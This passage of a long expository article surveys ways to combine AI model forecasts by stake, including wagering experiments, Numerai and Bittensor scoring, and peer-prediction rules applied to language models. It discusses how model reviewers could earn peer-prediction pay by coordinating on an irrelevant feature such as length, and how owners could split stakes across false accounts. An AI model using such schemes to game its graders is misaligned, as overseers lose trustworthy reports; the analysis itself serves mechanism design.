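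With four copies of Aloe, weighting answers by stake was almost as accurate as using the central network. The copies learned to stake heavily when they had the abstract and close to nothing when they didn't. On the medical exams, the combined forecast beat the best single model by 1.4 points. On MMLU, it did no better than Gemma 2 alone, within the margin of error. On the school science test, which used networks trained on MMLU, the combined forecast also failed to improve on Gemma 2.

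Luo and colleagues also adjusted each model's probabilities to match its actual accuracy before combining them. This raised the combined result for four different models on PubMedQA from 82.1% to 86.2%, above the central network's 84.8%. The central network used unadjusted forecasts, so the comparison doesn't show that stakes are better than central weights.

The clearest failure came with more participants. In BayesX, an artificial forecasting test, the correct probability is 10% or 90% without the evidence and closer to 50% with it. Only one copy of Gemma 2 received the evidence. The table gives the average distance between the combined forecast and the correct probability, in percentage points.

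| Copies | Plain average | Weighted by confidence | WALLA I | Central network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 44.0 | 8.7 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 38.9 | 44.6 | 16.0 | 7.1 |
| 12 | 40.8 | 44.6 | 24.0 | 7.9 |

Weighting by confidence did worst because the informed copy was the least confident. The learned stakes were always largest for the informed copy. But the combined forecast still became much worse as uninformed copies joined, while the central network's forecast hardly changed.

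The same thing happened less visibly on PubMedQA. Accuracy was 87.1% with eight copies, about the same as with four. But the gap between the Brier scores of the combined forecast and the best copy on each question grew from 0.05 with four copies to 0.12 with twelve, on the original scale from 0 to 2. The central network's gap stayed below 0.04. The uninformed copies moved the probabilities in the wrong direction, often without changing which answer had the highest probability.

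None of these experiments tested whether participants would report honestly. The models' forecasts were fixed, so no participant could have gained by misreporting. Only the proof supports the claim that they would report honestly.

### Adding an exact copy

Ideally, two exact copies of a model would together get the weight of one. Suppose one model forecasts 80% and another 40%, with equal stakes, so the combined forecast is 60%. Under the original rule, as in the Kelly market, adding a copy of the first model changes the forecast only if the copy has its own stake. If that stake equals each of the others, the forecast rises to 66.7%, the same as a plain average of the three forecasts.

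WALLA discounts the copy even if it has its own money, because neither copy can outscore the other. Suppose again that each model fully trusts its own forecast and knows what the others will say. Let *u* be each copy's stake divided by the stake of the 40% model. Under WALLA I, the rival makes up 1/(1 + *u*) of the stakes in a copy's baseline, and only that part gives the copy an advantage, so

$$u=\frac{1}{1+u}$$

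and *u* is about 0.62. The two copies together have 1.24 times the rival's weight, where a full discount would give them 1 and no discount would give them 2. Under WALLA II, the right-hand side is squared and *u* is about 0.47, so the pair has 0.93 times the rival's weight, slightly less than a single copy would have had.

| Copies of the 80% model | Plain average | WALLA I | WALLA II | Full discount |
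|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 62.1% | 59.3% | 60.0% |
| 10 | 76.4% | 69.5% | 64.8% | 60.0% |
| 100 | 79.6% | 76.2% | 72.0% | 60.0% |

Under WALLA I, the copies' combined weight grows roughly with the square root of their number. A hundred copies count as only about ten participants, but enough copies can still dominate the forecast.

BayesX allows a rough estimate of how much weight trained stakes gave the uninformed participants, because these were identical copies with identical inputs. Alone, an informed copy missed the correct probability by 10.3 points on average, and an uninformed one by 45.5. The group of twelve missed by 24.0 points, so the eleven uninformed copies must have had at least about 39% of the weight between them. That is much less than the 92% they would have in a plain average, but still far too much for eleven copies of a forecast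 made without the evidence.

These calculations assume that the copies choose their stakes separately. A single owner has a reason to create more copies, because the charge grows with the square of each stake, so splitting a stake reduces the total charge. If *c* is 0.25 and everyone else has staked 1 in total, the owner of the model with an advantage of 0.10 stakes 0.2 from one account and expects to earn 0.0100. With two accounts under WALLA I, the owner does best to stake about 0.15 from each and expects to earn 0.0148. The repair therefore removes the original rule's protection against false identities, and an organiser would have to verify who is behind each account.

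Discounting copies is also not the same as rewarding independence. Suppose nine copies of a model have a mean squared error of 0.04, measured against the true probabilities, and a tenth model has 0.05 but makes unrelated errors. Giving the tenth model half the weight would reduce the error to

$$\frac{0.04+0.05}{4}=0.0225$$

But the tenth model's expected advantage over the others is −0.01, so it should stake nothing under either version of WALLA. (In theory, the copies should then stake nothing either, since each can only tie with the rest.) The rule rewards participants for beating the others, but a model that does worse than the others on its own can still have information that would improve their forecast.

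### What a stake means to a model

The models in Luo and colleagues' experiments owned nothing, and the payout was only a number that the researchers used to train the staking networks. The researchers froze these networks before the final tests, so a bad stake in those tests had no effect on later behaviour.

If a company enters its model and puts up real money, it can respond to losses by retraining the staking network, buying better data or withdrawing. It may also want influence for its own sake, perhaps because customers notice which models count most. If each unit of stake is worth an extra *v* to the company, its best stake becomes

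$$\frac{a+v}{2c}$$

With *c* at 0.25 and *v* at 0.10, a company that expects its model to trail the others by 0.05 would still stake 0.1. The forecast can still be honest, but the weight no longer reflects the model's advantage. Zhou and colleagues found the same weakness in confidence scores.

An operator can also tell a model in the prompt that it has money to bet. Any effect must then come from what the model has already learned about betting.

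### A pilot with imaginary coins

Todasco (2025) tested such a prompt in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*. Six models answered 100 questions in mathematics and logic. Three other models, Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max, then predicted whether each answer was right. They did this in four rounds of 25 questions and received the results after each round.

In the control runs, the models only predicted "yes" or "no". In the betting runs, they also had a million imaginary coins, could stake between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds, and were told to finish with as many coins as possible. Each model did three runs of each kind, which gave 5,400 predictions per condition.

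The betting runs were right 81.5% of the time and the control runs 79.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). Two of Grok's three betting runs also had identical accuracy in every round, so the nine betting runs were less varied than one might expect.

The size of the bets was more informative.

| Stake in coins | Bets | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 74% |
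| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 99% |

Todasco concludes that betting reveals how confident a model is, which a "yes" or "no" does not. That is true to an extent, but part of the link between bet size and accuracy probably comes from the design. A model could not stake more in a round than it owned, so with 150 bets in the first round its average stake was at most about 6,700 coins. By the last round the average balance had grown to 4.3 million, which allowed an average stake of almost 29,000. Accuracy in the betting runs also rose, from 75% to 87%, so large bets would have been right more often even if their size had depended only on the round. An analysis within each round would separate the effect of confidence from the effect of the round.

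The task was also easier than the 99% suggests. Four of the answering models were right on 90% to 97% of the questions, and the other two on 22% and 38%. Always predicting that the four would be right and the two wrong would have been correct 86% of the time, which is higher than the accuracy in either condition. Much of the forecasting models' task was to learn which answering models were weak. Accuracy improved more across the rounds with betting (12.0 points) than without it (2.9 points), but the betting runs started four points lower.

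The payouts also gave the models no reason to vary their stakes smoothly. At even odds, the expected gain is proportional to the stake. This is also nearly true for small stakes under the original wagering rule. To maximize its expected balance, a model should have put 100,000 coins on each of its ten most confident predictions in the first round and almost nothing on the rest. The models spread their bets instead, perhaps because they had learned from human writing that careful gamblers do so.

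Todasco's pilot had no condition in which the models only stated a probability, so it can't show whether a stake reveals more than asking a model directly how confident it is. An operator using stakes as weights would also have to check that they mean the same thing across models. In the first round of one run, Qwen staked a single coin on every prediction, so its forecasts would have had almost no effect on a weighted average with the other two models.

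## Numerai and Bittensor, two networks that weight by stake

The models in the wagering experiments had nothing to lose, but two networks have run for years on stakes that cost real money. Numerai, a hedge fund in San Francisco, weights stock predictions by the amount their owners have staked on them. Bittensor, a network that pays people in cryptocurrency for running AI models, uses stakes to weight the judges who score those models.

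### From a submission to a payout

Numerai gives participants stock-market data disguised so that nobody can match a row to a company. Each participant trains a model and submits one number per stock in each round, with a new round opening five days a week. According to Numerai's *FAQ*, the company sees only those numbers unless the participant chooses to upload the model. Some participants are now AI agents, which can build models and submit predictions through a dedicated interface.

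Participants may stake NMR, Numerai's cryptocurrency, only on their own predictions. Numerai's *Definitions* describes the combined model that the fund trades on as a stake-weighted average of the submissions. Numerai scores unstaked predictions the same way as staked ones, but they have no weight in the average.

The score depends on 60 trading days of returns, so each stake stays locked for about 12 weeks and up to 64 rounds run at once. Someone with 64 NMR might therefore stake 1 NMR per round. Numerai's *Staking* gives the current return on a stake as

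$$8\times\text{correlation}+32\times\text{contribution}$$

with a maximum of +200% and a minimum of −100%. Correlation here is between the prediction and a target based on the stocks' later returns, after Numerai has removed the effects of common risk factors. Contribution measures what the prediction adds to the combined model. This rule applies to rounds opened since 6 November 2026, so its first final payouts are due in early 2027. For rounds from 14 November, Numerai also scheduled a cut in the winnings of models whose predictions change a lot between rounds.

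If the return is positive, Numerai pays the participant extra NMR from its own funds. If it is negative, Numerai destroys that share of the stake. The company points out that nobody receives the destroyed tokens, so it has no reason to want participants to lose. (Destroying tokens does make the remaining ones scarcer, which could slightly benefit every holder, including Numerai.)

Because the payout is proportional to the stake, a stake shows whether a participant expects to gain but not how much, as with the original wagering rule. The unequal limits can also reward gambling. If a model's return before the limits is equally likely to be +150% or −150%, its owner gains 25% on average, because the loss is capped at 100%.

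### Why Numerai pays for contribution

Numerai already has benchmark models that correlate well with the target. Another model like them adds little to the combined model, so Numerai has reason not to pay for correlation alone.

Numerai first scored each participant's contribution by removing them from the combined model and measuring how much worse the rest became. Numerai's *MMC(2)* replaced this with a score for only the part of a prediction that the combined model lacked. A later measure, True Contribution, was meant to capture the effect on the fund's actual portfolio. When Numerai first calculated it by removing participants one at a time, identical predictions got different scores if their stakes differed, and unstaked models always scored zero. The final version instead estimated how much the portfolio's return would change if a participant's stake rose slightly.

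Participants couldn't calculate True Contribution themselves, and it changed with the settings of the program that built the portfolio. It was also optional, so people with unhelpful models could choose to be paid for correlation alone. Numerai complained in a 2023 forum post, *Changing Scoring & Payouts Again To MMC Only*, that many large stakers were persistently hurting the portfolio without losing their stakes. Stakes had returned 30.65% on average over a year in which the fund did poorly. Numerai announced that it would pay only for contribution and said it hoped fewer people would stake as a result.

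One participant replied that the 20 largest stakes carried 50.6% of the weight in the combined model, and that 12 of them, with below-average results, carried 38.8%. The participant wanted larger payouts and losses, so that weight would move to the better models faster. Another objected that forcing people to bet too much would ruin good forecasters along with bad ones, as the Kelly rule implies.

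Numerai kept some pay for correlation when it brought back the contribution score in January 2024. It has changed the multipliers three times since.

| Rounds from | Correlation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 0.5 | 2 |
| January 2026 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 28 August 2026 | 3 | 15 |
| 6 November 2026 | 8 | 32 |

The multipliers grew partly because Numerai also changed the scores and how stakes are divided among rounds, so the rows don't show how much more a participant can earn.

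### What an accurate copy earns

Numerai's *Meta Model Contribution (MMC)* gives the formula behind the contribution score. Let *p* be the participant's predictions for *n* stocks, *m* the combined model's predictions, and *y* the target with its mean subtracted. After ranking *p* and *m* and rescaling each to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, Numerai calculates

$$\frac1n\;y\cdot\left(p-\frac{p\cdot m}{m\cdot m}\,m\right)$$

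The bracket removes the part of *p* that the combined model already contains. What remains earns a positive score if it moves with the target. The formula can also be written as

$$\sigma_y\,(c_p-\rho\,c_m)$$

where *c*ₚ and *c*ₘ are the correlations of the participant's predictions and the combined model with the target, ρ is their correlation with each other, and σ is the target's standard deviation.

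The November rule applies this idea after Numerai has removed common risk factors from the predictions. In the example below, the combined model has a correlation of 0.020 with the target. The payouts are calculated on the assumption that the new target has the same standard deviation as Numerai's older ones, which works out at about 0.22.

| Model | Correlation with target | Correlation with combined model | Pay for correlation | Pay for contribution | Total |
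|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the combined model | 0.020 | 1.0 | 16.0% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Less accurate but original | 0.015 | 0.2 | 12.0% | 7.9% | 19.9% |
| Weak and similar | 0.005 | 0.8 | 4.0% | −7.9% | −3.9% |

If Numerai paid only for contribution, the copy would earn nothing despite being the most accurate of the three. Under the current rule it still earns 16%. The rule multiplies contribution by 32 and accuracy by 8, but contribution is measured on a smaller scale, and after adjusting for this the multipliers are about 7 and 8. Copying is realistic because participants can download the benchmark models' predictions and submit them as their own.

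The original model earns the most, although it is less accurate than the copy. Under the wagering rules in the previous section, a model that did worse than the others had no reason to stake, even if its errors were unrelated to theirs, but contribution pay gives it a reason.

In the forum thread *MMC staking starts Jan 2, 2024*, participants objected that this underpays the people who built the combined model. If that model predicted perfectly, every contribution would be zero, and nobody would have a reason to keep supplying it. Another poster replied that a model with good correlation and no contribution gives Numerai no new information. Both points are fair, because the score measures what a little more of a model would add. That is useful for adjusting weights, but it is a poor measure of the value of what the model already supplies.

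Paying for correlation also protects the fund against very large stakes. Suppose one participant held so much stake that the combined model was nearly a copy of theirs. Their contribution would be close to zero even if both models were badly wrong, so only the correlation term could reduce the stake.

### Numerai's results

Numerai says in its FAQ that it does not disclose the fund's performance, but the press has reported some figures. According to Hedgeweek (2025), the fund lost 17% in 2023 and gained 25% in 2024, which together would have turned $100 into about $104. By August 2025 the fund was up about 6% for the year, compared with 7% for an index of similar funds, according to Benzinga's *Numerai Secures Up To $500M Commitment From JPMorgan Asset Management* (2025).

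In the most recent news, Hedgeweek's *Numerai AUM surges towards $1bn as AI hedge fund prepares soft-close*, published on 2 December 2026, reports a company announcement that the fund's assets had grown from about $540 million to more than $900 million in a year. The article does not include the fund's returns.

When Numerai announced the January 2024 change, it said that its performance had been most stable when it paid for contribution. The fund's best reported year followed the return to contribution pay, but Benzinga reports that Numerai had also begun to cut losing positions faster. A fund's returns depend on its trading and risk controls as well as its predictions. Testing whether stakes make good weights would require comparing the combined model with a plain average of the same submissions, and none of these reports includes that comparison.

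### How Bittensor scores models

Bittensor consists of separate markets called subnets, each for one kind of work, such as answering text prompts or translating. People called miners run the models that do the work. Validators test and score the miners, and other holders of the network's token, TAO, can add their stake to a validator they trust. The network pays all three groups in newly created TAO.

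In *BitTensor*, Rao, Steeves and colleagues (2021) set out the original design, in which models rank each other. Nobody could check whether a ranking was honest, so participants would rank themselves and their friends highly. The design therefore pays little to anyone whom the holders of most of the stake do not trust, and they claim that this resists collusion by groups with up to half the stake. In their short simulation, a dishonest group that starts with 49% of the stake has almost none after 100 rounds. But the simulation treats the two sides identically apart from their starting stakes, so if the honest side had started with 49%, it would have lost almost all its stake instead.

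The later version, called Yuma Consensus, limits scores directly. For each miner, the network finds the highest score supported by validators who hold at least half of the stake, and reduces any higher score to that ceiling. It then adds up each miner's scores, weighted by the validators' stakes, and pays miners in proportion to their totals. Here three validators score two miners, X and Y.

| Validator | Stake | Score for X | Score for Y |
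|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 30% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 25% | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The ceiling is 0.5 for both miners, so B's 0.6 and C's 0.9 each count as 0.5. The totals are 0.40 for X and 0.47 for Y, which gives Y 54% of the miners' pay. Without the ceiling, Y would have received 57%. Low scores have no such limit, so C's 0.1 for X counts in full.

Validators earn more if they have more stake and if their scores agree with the consensus. If the penalty for disagreement is at full strength and the scores stay the same for long enough, C receives only 17% of the validators' pay with 25% of the stake, while A receives 52% with 45% of the stake. The formula can't account for the possibility that C is the only validator who noticed that Y's model is much better.

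If C now buys enough TAO to hold 60% of the stake, leaving A with 25% and B with 15%, the ceilings become C's own scores, 0.1 for X and 0.9 for Y. Although the models' answers haven't changed, Y's share of the miners' pay rises to 88%, and C collects 73% of the validators' pay.

Numerai uses stake to weight answers, while Bittensor uses it to weight the validators, who score the miners. A subnet's creator can tell validators to check miners against something outside the network, but the consensus rule combines only the validators' scores.

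### Stake, quality and reward on Bittensor

In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) analysed 6.7 million daily records from 121,567 wallets (accounts that hold tokens) across all 64 subnets. Both work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, so they are independent of Bittensor but may have an interest in the findings.

In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could together control a majority. These figures include miners, whose stakes do not affect the scores. Among validators alone, the top 1% still held 66% of the stake in the median subnet. Wallets also don't correspond exactly to people, since one person can own several and a validator's stake may come from many supporters.

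Lui and Sun then measured how closely stake, performance and reward went together in each subnet.

| Correlation | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Stake and performance | 0.45 to 0.65 | about 0 |
| Performance and reward | about 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

Lui and Sun conclude that stake overwhelmingly drives rewards and that quality matters little. For validators, the first claim must be true, because the formula multiplies their scores by their stake. It is less clear for miners, whose own stake doesn't appear in the reward formula Lui and Sun give. Miners who earn a lot of TAO may keep it as stake, which would also produce a correlation between stake and rewards.

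The study measures performance by "trust", which is also a measure of agreement. A miner's trust comes from the validators' scores, and a validator's trust comes from how closely its scores match the consensus. The study therefore can't show whether Bittensor pays for good answers. Its data end on 12 February 2025, the day before a major change to how the network values subnets, so the figures may not describe Bittensor today.

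Lui and Sun tested several remedies by recalculating past rewards. Adding a bonus of up to 20% for trusted participants raised the correlation between miners' performance and reward by only 0.009. Making the split of rewards depend on performance raised it by up to 0.04. Mixing trust directly into the miners' rankings raised it by up to 0.36, but almost eliminated the link between stake and reward. Since trust measures agreement, all three would pay people more for agreeing with the validators who hold the most stake.

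To make takeovers harder, they suggest ignoring any part of a wallet's stake above the 88th percentile. The share of wallets needed for a majority would then rise from 1% or 2% to about 20%. But this assumes large holders would leave their stakes where they are. Someone who reached the cap could move the excess to new wallets, unless opening them was expensive or the network could link them to their owner.

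### Bought weight and earned weight

A Numerai participant whose predictions fail loses part of their stake, and the fund's investors lose money if it traded on those predictions. On Bittensor, a validator who gives bad scores may earn less, but the reward formulas don't take away its stake. Much of the cost falls on the miners it underrates and on other TAO holders, whose share of the total supply shrinks as the network creates tokens to pay for poor work.

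Losses on Numerai also depend on an outside result. The company chooses the target and can change the scoring rules, but neither it nor the participants decide what stocks return over the next 60 trading days. Bittensor's consensus rule uses no such result, so a mistake can go uncorrected if the holders of most of the stake share it.

Anyone can buy either token, so a large stake on either network may reflect money instead of skill. Earning weight on Numerai is slow. Numerai calculates that a participant who makes a steady 10% per round and restakes the winnings would increase their stake by about 47% in a year. At that rate, someone with a twentieth of a large holder's stake would need nearly eight years to catch up, even if the larger stake didn't grow. A newcomer with enough money could buy an equally large stake on an exchange immediately.

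The weight someone buys for a bad model does shrink on Numerai, but also slowly. If the weak model in the earlier example lost 3.9% every round, its owner would have about 15% less stake after a year. On Bittensor, the validator who bought 60% of the stake received 73% of the validators' pay, so a purchased majority can grow even if its owner has never been right.

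## Paying for judgements that no outcome will check

Numerai can wait 60 trading days and then check how the stocks performed. Many questions that people ask AI models never have an outcome to check. Gensyn's *Markets That Explain Themselves*, a post promoting the company's own kind of market, gives examples such as whether a policy worked as promised, or which of two models is better for a particular job. Other questions will be answered, but too late for whoever has to decide.

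Even a market with a closing date may depend on somebody's opinion. In mid-2025, Polymarket traders had staked hundreds of millions of dollars on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy had worn a suit. The answer changed from yes to no over nine days of disputes, and a vote weighted by token holdings settled it.

Scores, markets and wagers compare a judgement with an outcome. Without an outcome, an organiser can only compare the judgement with other judgements, such as a judge's verdict on a debate. Bittensor's validators earn more by agreeing with the consensus, which gives them a reason to hide an unusual opinion. Peer prediction also pays people by comparing their reports, but it sets the payments so that someone with an unusual opinion can still earn the most by reporting it.

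### Two reviewers who never learn the answer

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed the method for ratings of products and sellers. In an invented example, Ann and Ben each check an AI-written summary of a long document. Everyone knows that 90% of such summaries are sound and that each reviewer's impression is right 80% of the time. Nobody will ever find out whether this summary is sound.

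Ann thinks the summary looks misleading. Since most summaries are sound, she still puts a 62% probability on Ben thinking it looks sound. If the organiser paid them for matching answers, she would expect to earn more by saying "sound".

Peer prediction instead pays Ann according to how well her report predicts Ben's. The organiser converts her report into a probability that Ben will say "sound": 78% if she says "sound" and 62% if she says "misleading". A proper scoring rule then scores that probability against Ben's report. If the payment is 1 minus the Brier score, Ann, who believes "misleading" is the right answer, expects 0.763 from saying so and 0.735 from saying "sound". The honest report earns more because it gives the organiser the probability she actually holds.

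This assumes that Ben is honest too. Honesty by both is an equilibrium, which means that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. But it is also an equilibrium for both to say "sound" every time without reading anything, in which case the organiser learns nothing. Each reviewer then earns 0.953 per summary, compared with an average of 0.813 when both are honest.

### Making constant answers worthless

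Later designs remove this reward by comparing reports across many tasks. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, apply a payment rule devised by Yuqing Kong to language models that check another model's answers. The organiser divides the tasks into two batches and counts how often a pair of reviewers gave each combination of answers. Suppose that in a batch of ten, Ann and Ben both said "sound" six times and "misleading" twice, and disagreed once in each direction. The determinant of this two-by-two table is

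$$6\times2-1\times1=11$$

The payment is this determinant multiplied by the determinant for the other batch, so it is 121 if the batches are alike. If Ann always says "sound", part of each table contains only zeros, so both determinants are 0 and she earns nothing.

The determinant measures how much one reviewer's reports reveal about the other's. It can be estimated without bias from a finite number of tasks, whereas Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure, cannot, as *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) explains.

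Chen and colleagues prove that honest reporting earns at least as much as any other strategy, whatever the other reviewers do. (A reviewer who reversed every answer would earn the same, because both determinants would change sign and their product would not change.) But the proof assumes that reviewers can respond only to their honest impressions. Suppose Ann and Ben both say "sound" whenever a summary is longer than 200 words, and half the summaries in each batch are. They agree every time, so each determinant is 5 × 5 = 25 and the payment is 625, about five times what they earned by reading. The rule makes constant answers worthless, but it rewards agreement about length just as it rewards agreement about the truth.

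### The surprisingly popular answer

The majority may be wrong even when everyone reports honestly. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. They then choose the answer that is more common than people predicted.

One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who say yes expect almost everyone to agree, while those who say no expect to be outnumbered. Both groups therefore predict a high "yes" vote. The actual "yes" vote is lower than predicted, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer.

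A simple model shows why this can work. Suppose 60% of people lean towards yes if Philadelphia is not the capital, and 90% do if it is. People know these two figures, start out thinking both cases equally likely, and treat their own leaning as evidence. Someone who leans towards yes then puts the chance that Philadelphia is the capital at 60%, and predicts that 78% of people will say yes. Someone who leans towards no puts the chance at 20% and predicts 66%. Both predictions fall between 60% and 90%, while the actual vote is either 60% or 90%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so the actual vote is 60%, below the average prediction of 73%, and the rule picks "no". If Philadelphia were the capital, the actual vote would be 90%, above an average prediction of 77%, and the rule would pick "yes".

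Asking people how confident they are can't replace asking for predictions. Prelec and colleagues construct two yes-or-no questions. On both, two thirds of people vote yes, the yes voters are 67% confident and the no voters are 83% confident. The right answer is no to one question and yes to the other, so any rule that uses only votes and confidence must get one of them wrong.

The surprisingly popular rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote across 490 two-option questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 48% fewer on state capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge. On the art questions, professionals knew that expensive works are rare, so each leaned towards a low price, and the majority vote counted this shared knowledge once per person. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of being right, but the majority was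 right only 10% of the time. The rule corrected for this by lowering the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

The theorem behind the rule assumes a large crowd of people who answer honestly and understand how the vote would split in each case. It guarantees only the answer that best fits the crowd's evidence, which may itself be misleading. The rule can't find an informed minority if nobody in the crowd has heard of Harrisburg.

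### Bayesian truth serum

The same comparison between actual and predicted votes can determine what people earn. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, pays each person partly for predicting the vote accurately and partly for giving an answer that is more common than predicted. If a share *x* of people give an answer and the geometric mean of their predictions for it is *y*, everyone who gives that answer receives

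$$\ln\frac{x}{y}$$

These are the scores in the Philadelphia model.

| | Philadelphia is not the capital | Philadelphia is the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Actual "yes" vote | 60% | 90% |
| Average prediction | 73% | 77% |
| Score for saying yes | −0.20 | 0.16 |
| Score for saying no | 0.42 | −0.83 |

Someone who leans towards yes thinks the right-hand column is 60% likely, and expects 0.02 from saying yes and −0.33 from saying no. Someone who leans towards no thinks it is only 20% likely, and expects 0.17 from saying no and −0.12 from saying yes. Both expect to do best by answering honestly, even though the second person expects to be in the minority.

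In Miller and colleagues' method, the organiser had to know in advance how common each impression was. The method here gets that information from the respondents' predictions, but it still requires them to share the same background beliefs. If everyone says yes and predicts that everyone will, they all score zero.

### Markets that settle themselves

A market can also settle bets without an outcome by using the forecast of a later, better-informed participant instead. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market in which people arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. When it closes, the final forecast settles the earlier bets.

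Suppose someone moves the forecast from 50% to 70%. In the earlier example of Hanson's market maker, that trade made $33.6 if the event happened and lost $51.1 if it did not. If the final forecast is 90%, the self-resolving market pays a mixture of the two:

$$0.9\times33.6-0.1\times51.1=25.1$$

If the final forecast is 20%, the trader loses about $34.

The last participant has seen everyone's forecasts and has some evidence of their own. Honest forecasters can't predict which way later evidence will move the forecast, so on average they expect the final forecast to equal their own. But a forecaster might exaggerate to push the final forecast in a profitable direction. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore pay a flat fee to the last *k* participants and score only the people before them. Evidence from at least *k* later participants then dilutes each scored person's influence on the final forecast.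 The market closes at a random time, so nobody knows, while forecasting, whether they will be scored.

The required *k* depends on how good the evidence is. Suppose each person has one piece of evidence that points the right way 80% of the time. By the paper's bound, 21 later participants are enough for the final forecast a person should expect to be within one percentage point of their true belief. If the evidence is right only 60% of the time, the bound requires 149 later participants.

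If everyone repeats the opening forecast, nobody improves on it, so the scored participants earn nothing. This is still an equilibrium, but it is less attractive than honesty.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, and name experiments as the most important next step. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a 2024 survey, describes a market that was close to such an experiment. Traders bet on whether scientific findings would replicate, and the market correctly predicted 75% of the results. The replications took so long that the researchers paid traders according to the final prices. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the replication results, so the market doesn't show how they would have behaved in a self-resolving one.

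Gensyn objects to having participants judge each other's evidence because anyone qualified to do so may also have a financial stake in the answer. Its proposal in *Evidence Markets* (2026) pays people for evidence as well as forecasts, and can settle the market using that evidence. Someone or something must still judge how good each piece is.

### When more than the truth links the reports

The proof for self-resolving markets assumes that participants' evidence is independent given the true answer, and the Philadelphia model assumes the same about people's leanings. Under both assumptions, one person's report helps predict another's only because both depend on the truth.

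Shared false beliefs also make models' reports predictable. If every model in a self-resolving market holds the same false belief, each new forecast agrees with the last, and the market pays earlier participants for matching a final forecast that is also wrong. Increasing *k* doesn't help, because the extra models bring no new evidence.

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that models can agree even when there is nothing to know. They showed models random strings of 32 characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs chose the same letter more often than chance would explain, with an agreement coefficient as high as 0.35 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A mechanism that pays for mutual predictability would pay for these answers, as it paid Ann and Ben for measuring length.

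They also tried the surprisingly popular rule on five open models, with 25 answers from each model to yes-or-no questions from four sources. Neither this rule nor majority voting nor weighting by confidence consistently beat a single answer. On 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. The appendix says the rule brought large gains on this test, but the reported accuracies contradict that. The sample is small, but it shows that an answer can be surprisingly popular among models because they share a mistake.

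Agreement can be more informative on problems with many possible answers, because models that are wrong may give different wrong answers. When Liu's panel of models from different developers chose among 12 candidate solutions, picking by agreement beat every other method that lacked the answer key on every benchmark not already close to its ceiling.

In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Shuo Liu had four models judge 871 code-review items. Every variant of the truth serum was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote, a statistically significant difference. But the variants reduced calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, by 21% to 32%. Liu attributes both effects to the scores pulling confidence away from the extremes, and concludes that the serum is better for estimating confidence than for choosing answers.

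### Using how models predict one another

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, explain why the surprisingly popular rule can do worse than a vote, and they reverse the rule. They use the models' past answers to calculate how often one model gives a certain answer when another does, so they don't need an answer key or predictions from the models.

In one example, four models answer a two-option question. Two are always right and the other two guess. When both guessers are wrong, the vote splits 2–2. Because the two reliable models always agree, the predicted count for the right answer, based on the record, is 2.33 votes. It gets only 2, so the surprisingly popular rule picks the wrong answer, in effect penalising the reliable models for being predictable.

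Ai and colleagues' Inverse Surprising Popularity rule compares the votes with what the record would have predicted if the other models had given the opposite answers. The right answer wins here because it gets 2 votes, more than the predicted 1.67. They prove that the right answer's average lead over its predicted support is greatest under the inverse rule, smaller under majority voting and smallest under the surprisingly popular rule. The proof assumes that the models err independently given the truth and do at least as well as guessing.

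The Optimal Weight method is the log-odds vote described earlier, but with estimated accuracies. One version finds the accuracies that best explain how often the models agree. Another estimates them by treating the inverse rule's answers as correct. Both versions gave the same results for a group made up of GPT-4o and three smaller open models.

| Test | Majority vote | Inverse rule | Optimal Weight | Best single model |
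|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two replies is preferred (UltraFeedback) | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Who will leave a maternal health programme (ARMMAN) | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The gains over majority voting are small, between 0.5 and 1.5 points. On MMLU the best single model still did better, although an organiser without an answer key wouldn't know which model that was. Ai and colleagues also looked separately at the MMLU questions on which at least two models chose the same wrong option. Optimal Weight raised accuracy on these from 17.2% to 24.8%.

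The inverse rule favours models that usually agree, which is dangerous when they agree because they are copies. Suppose two of four models are copies that always give the same random guess, and the other two err independently and are each right 90% of the time. When the two good models agree on an answer and the copies give another, the good models are right 99% of the time. But the good models match on only 82% of questions and the copies match on all of them, so the inverse rule picks the copies' answer. Real models from one family are less alike than this. When Ai and colleagues pooled eight models, two from each of four families, both their methods still beat majority voting on all three tests.

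### Training models to report what they believe

Peer prediction has had clearer success in training models to be honest. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score a model's answer by how much it helps a small "expert" model predict another model's answer:

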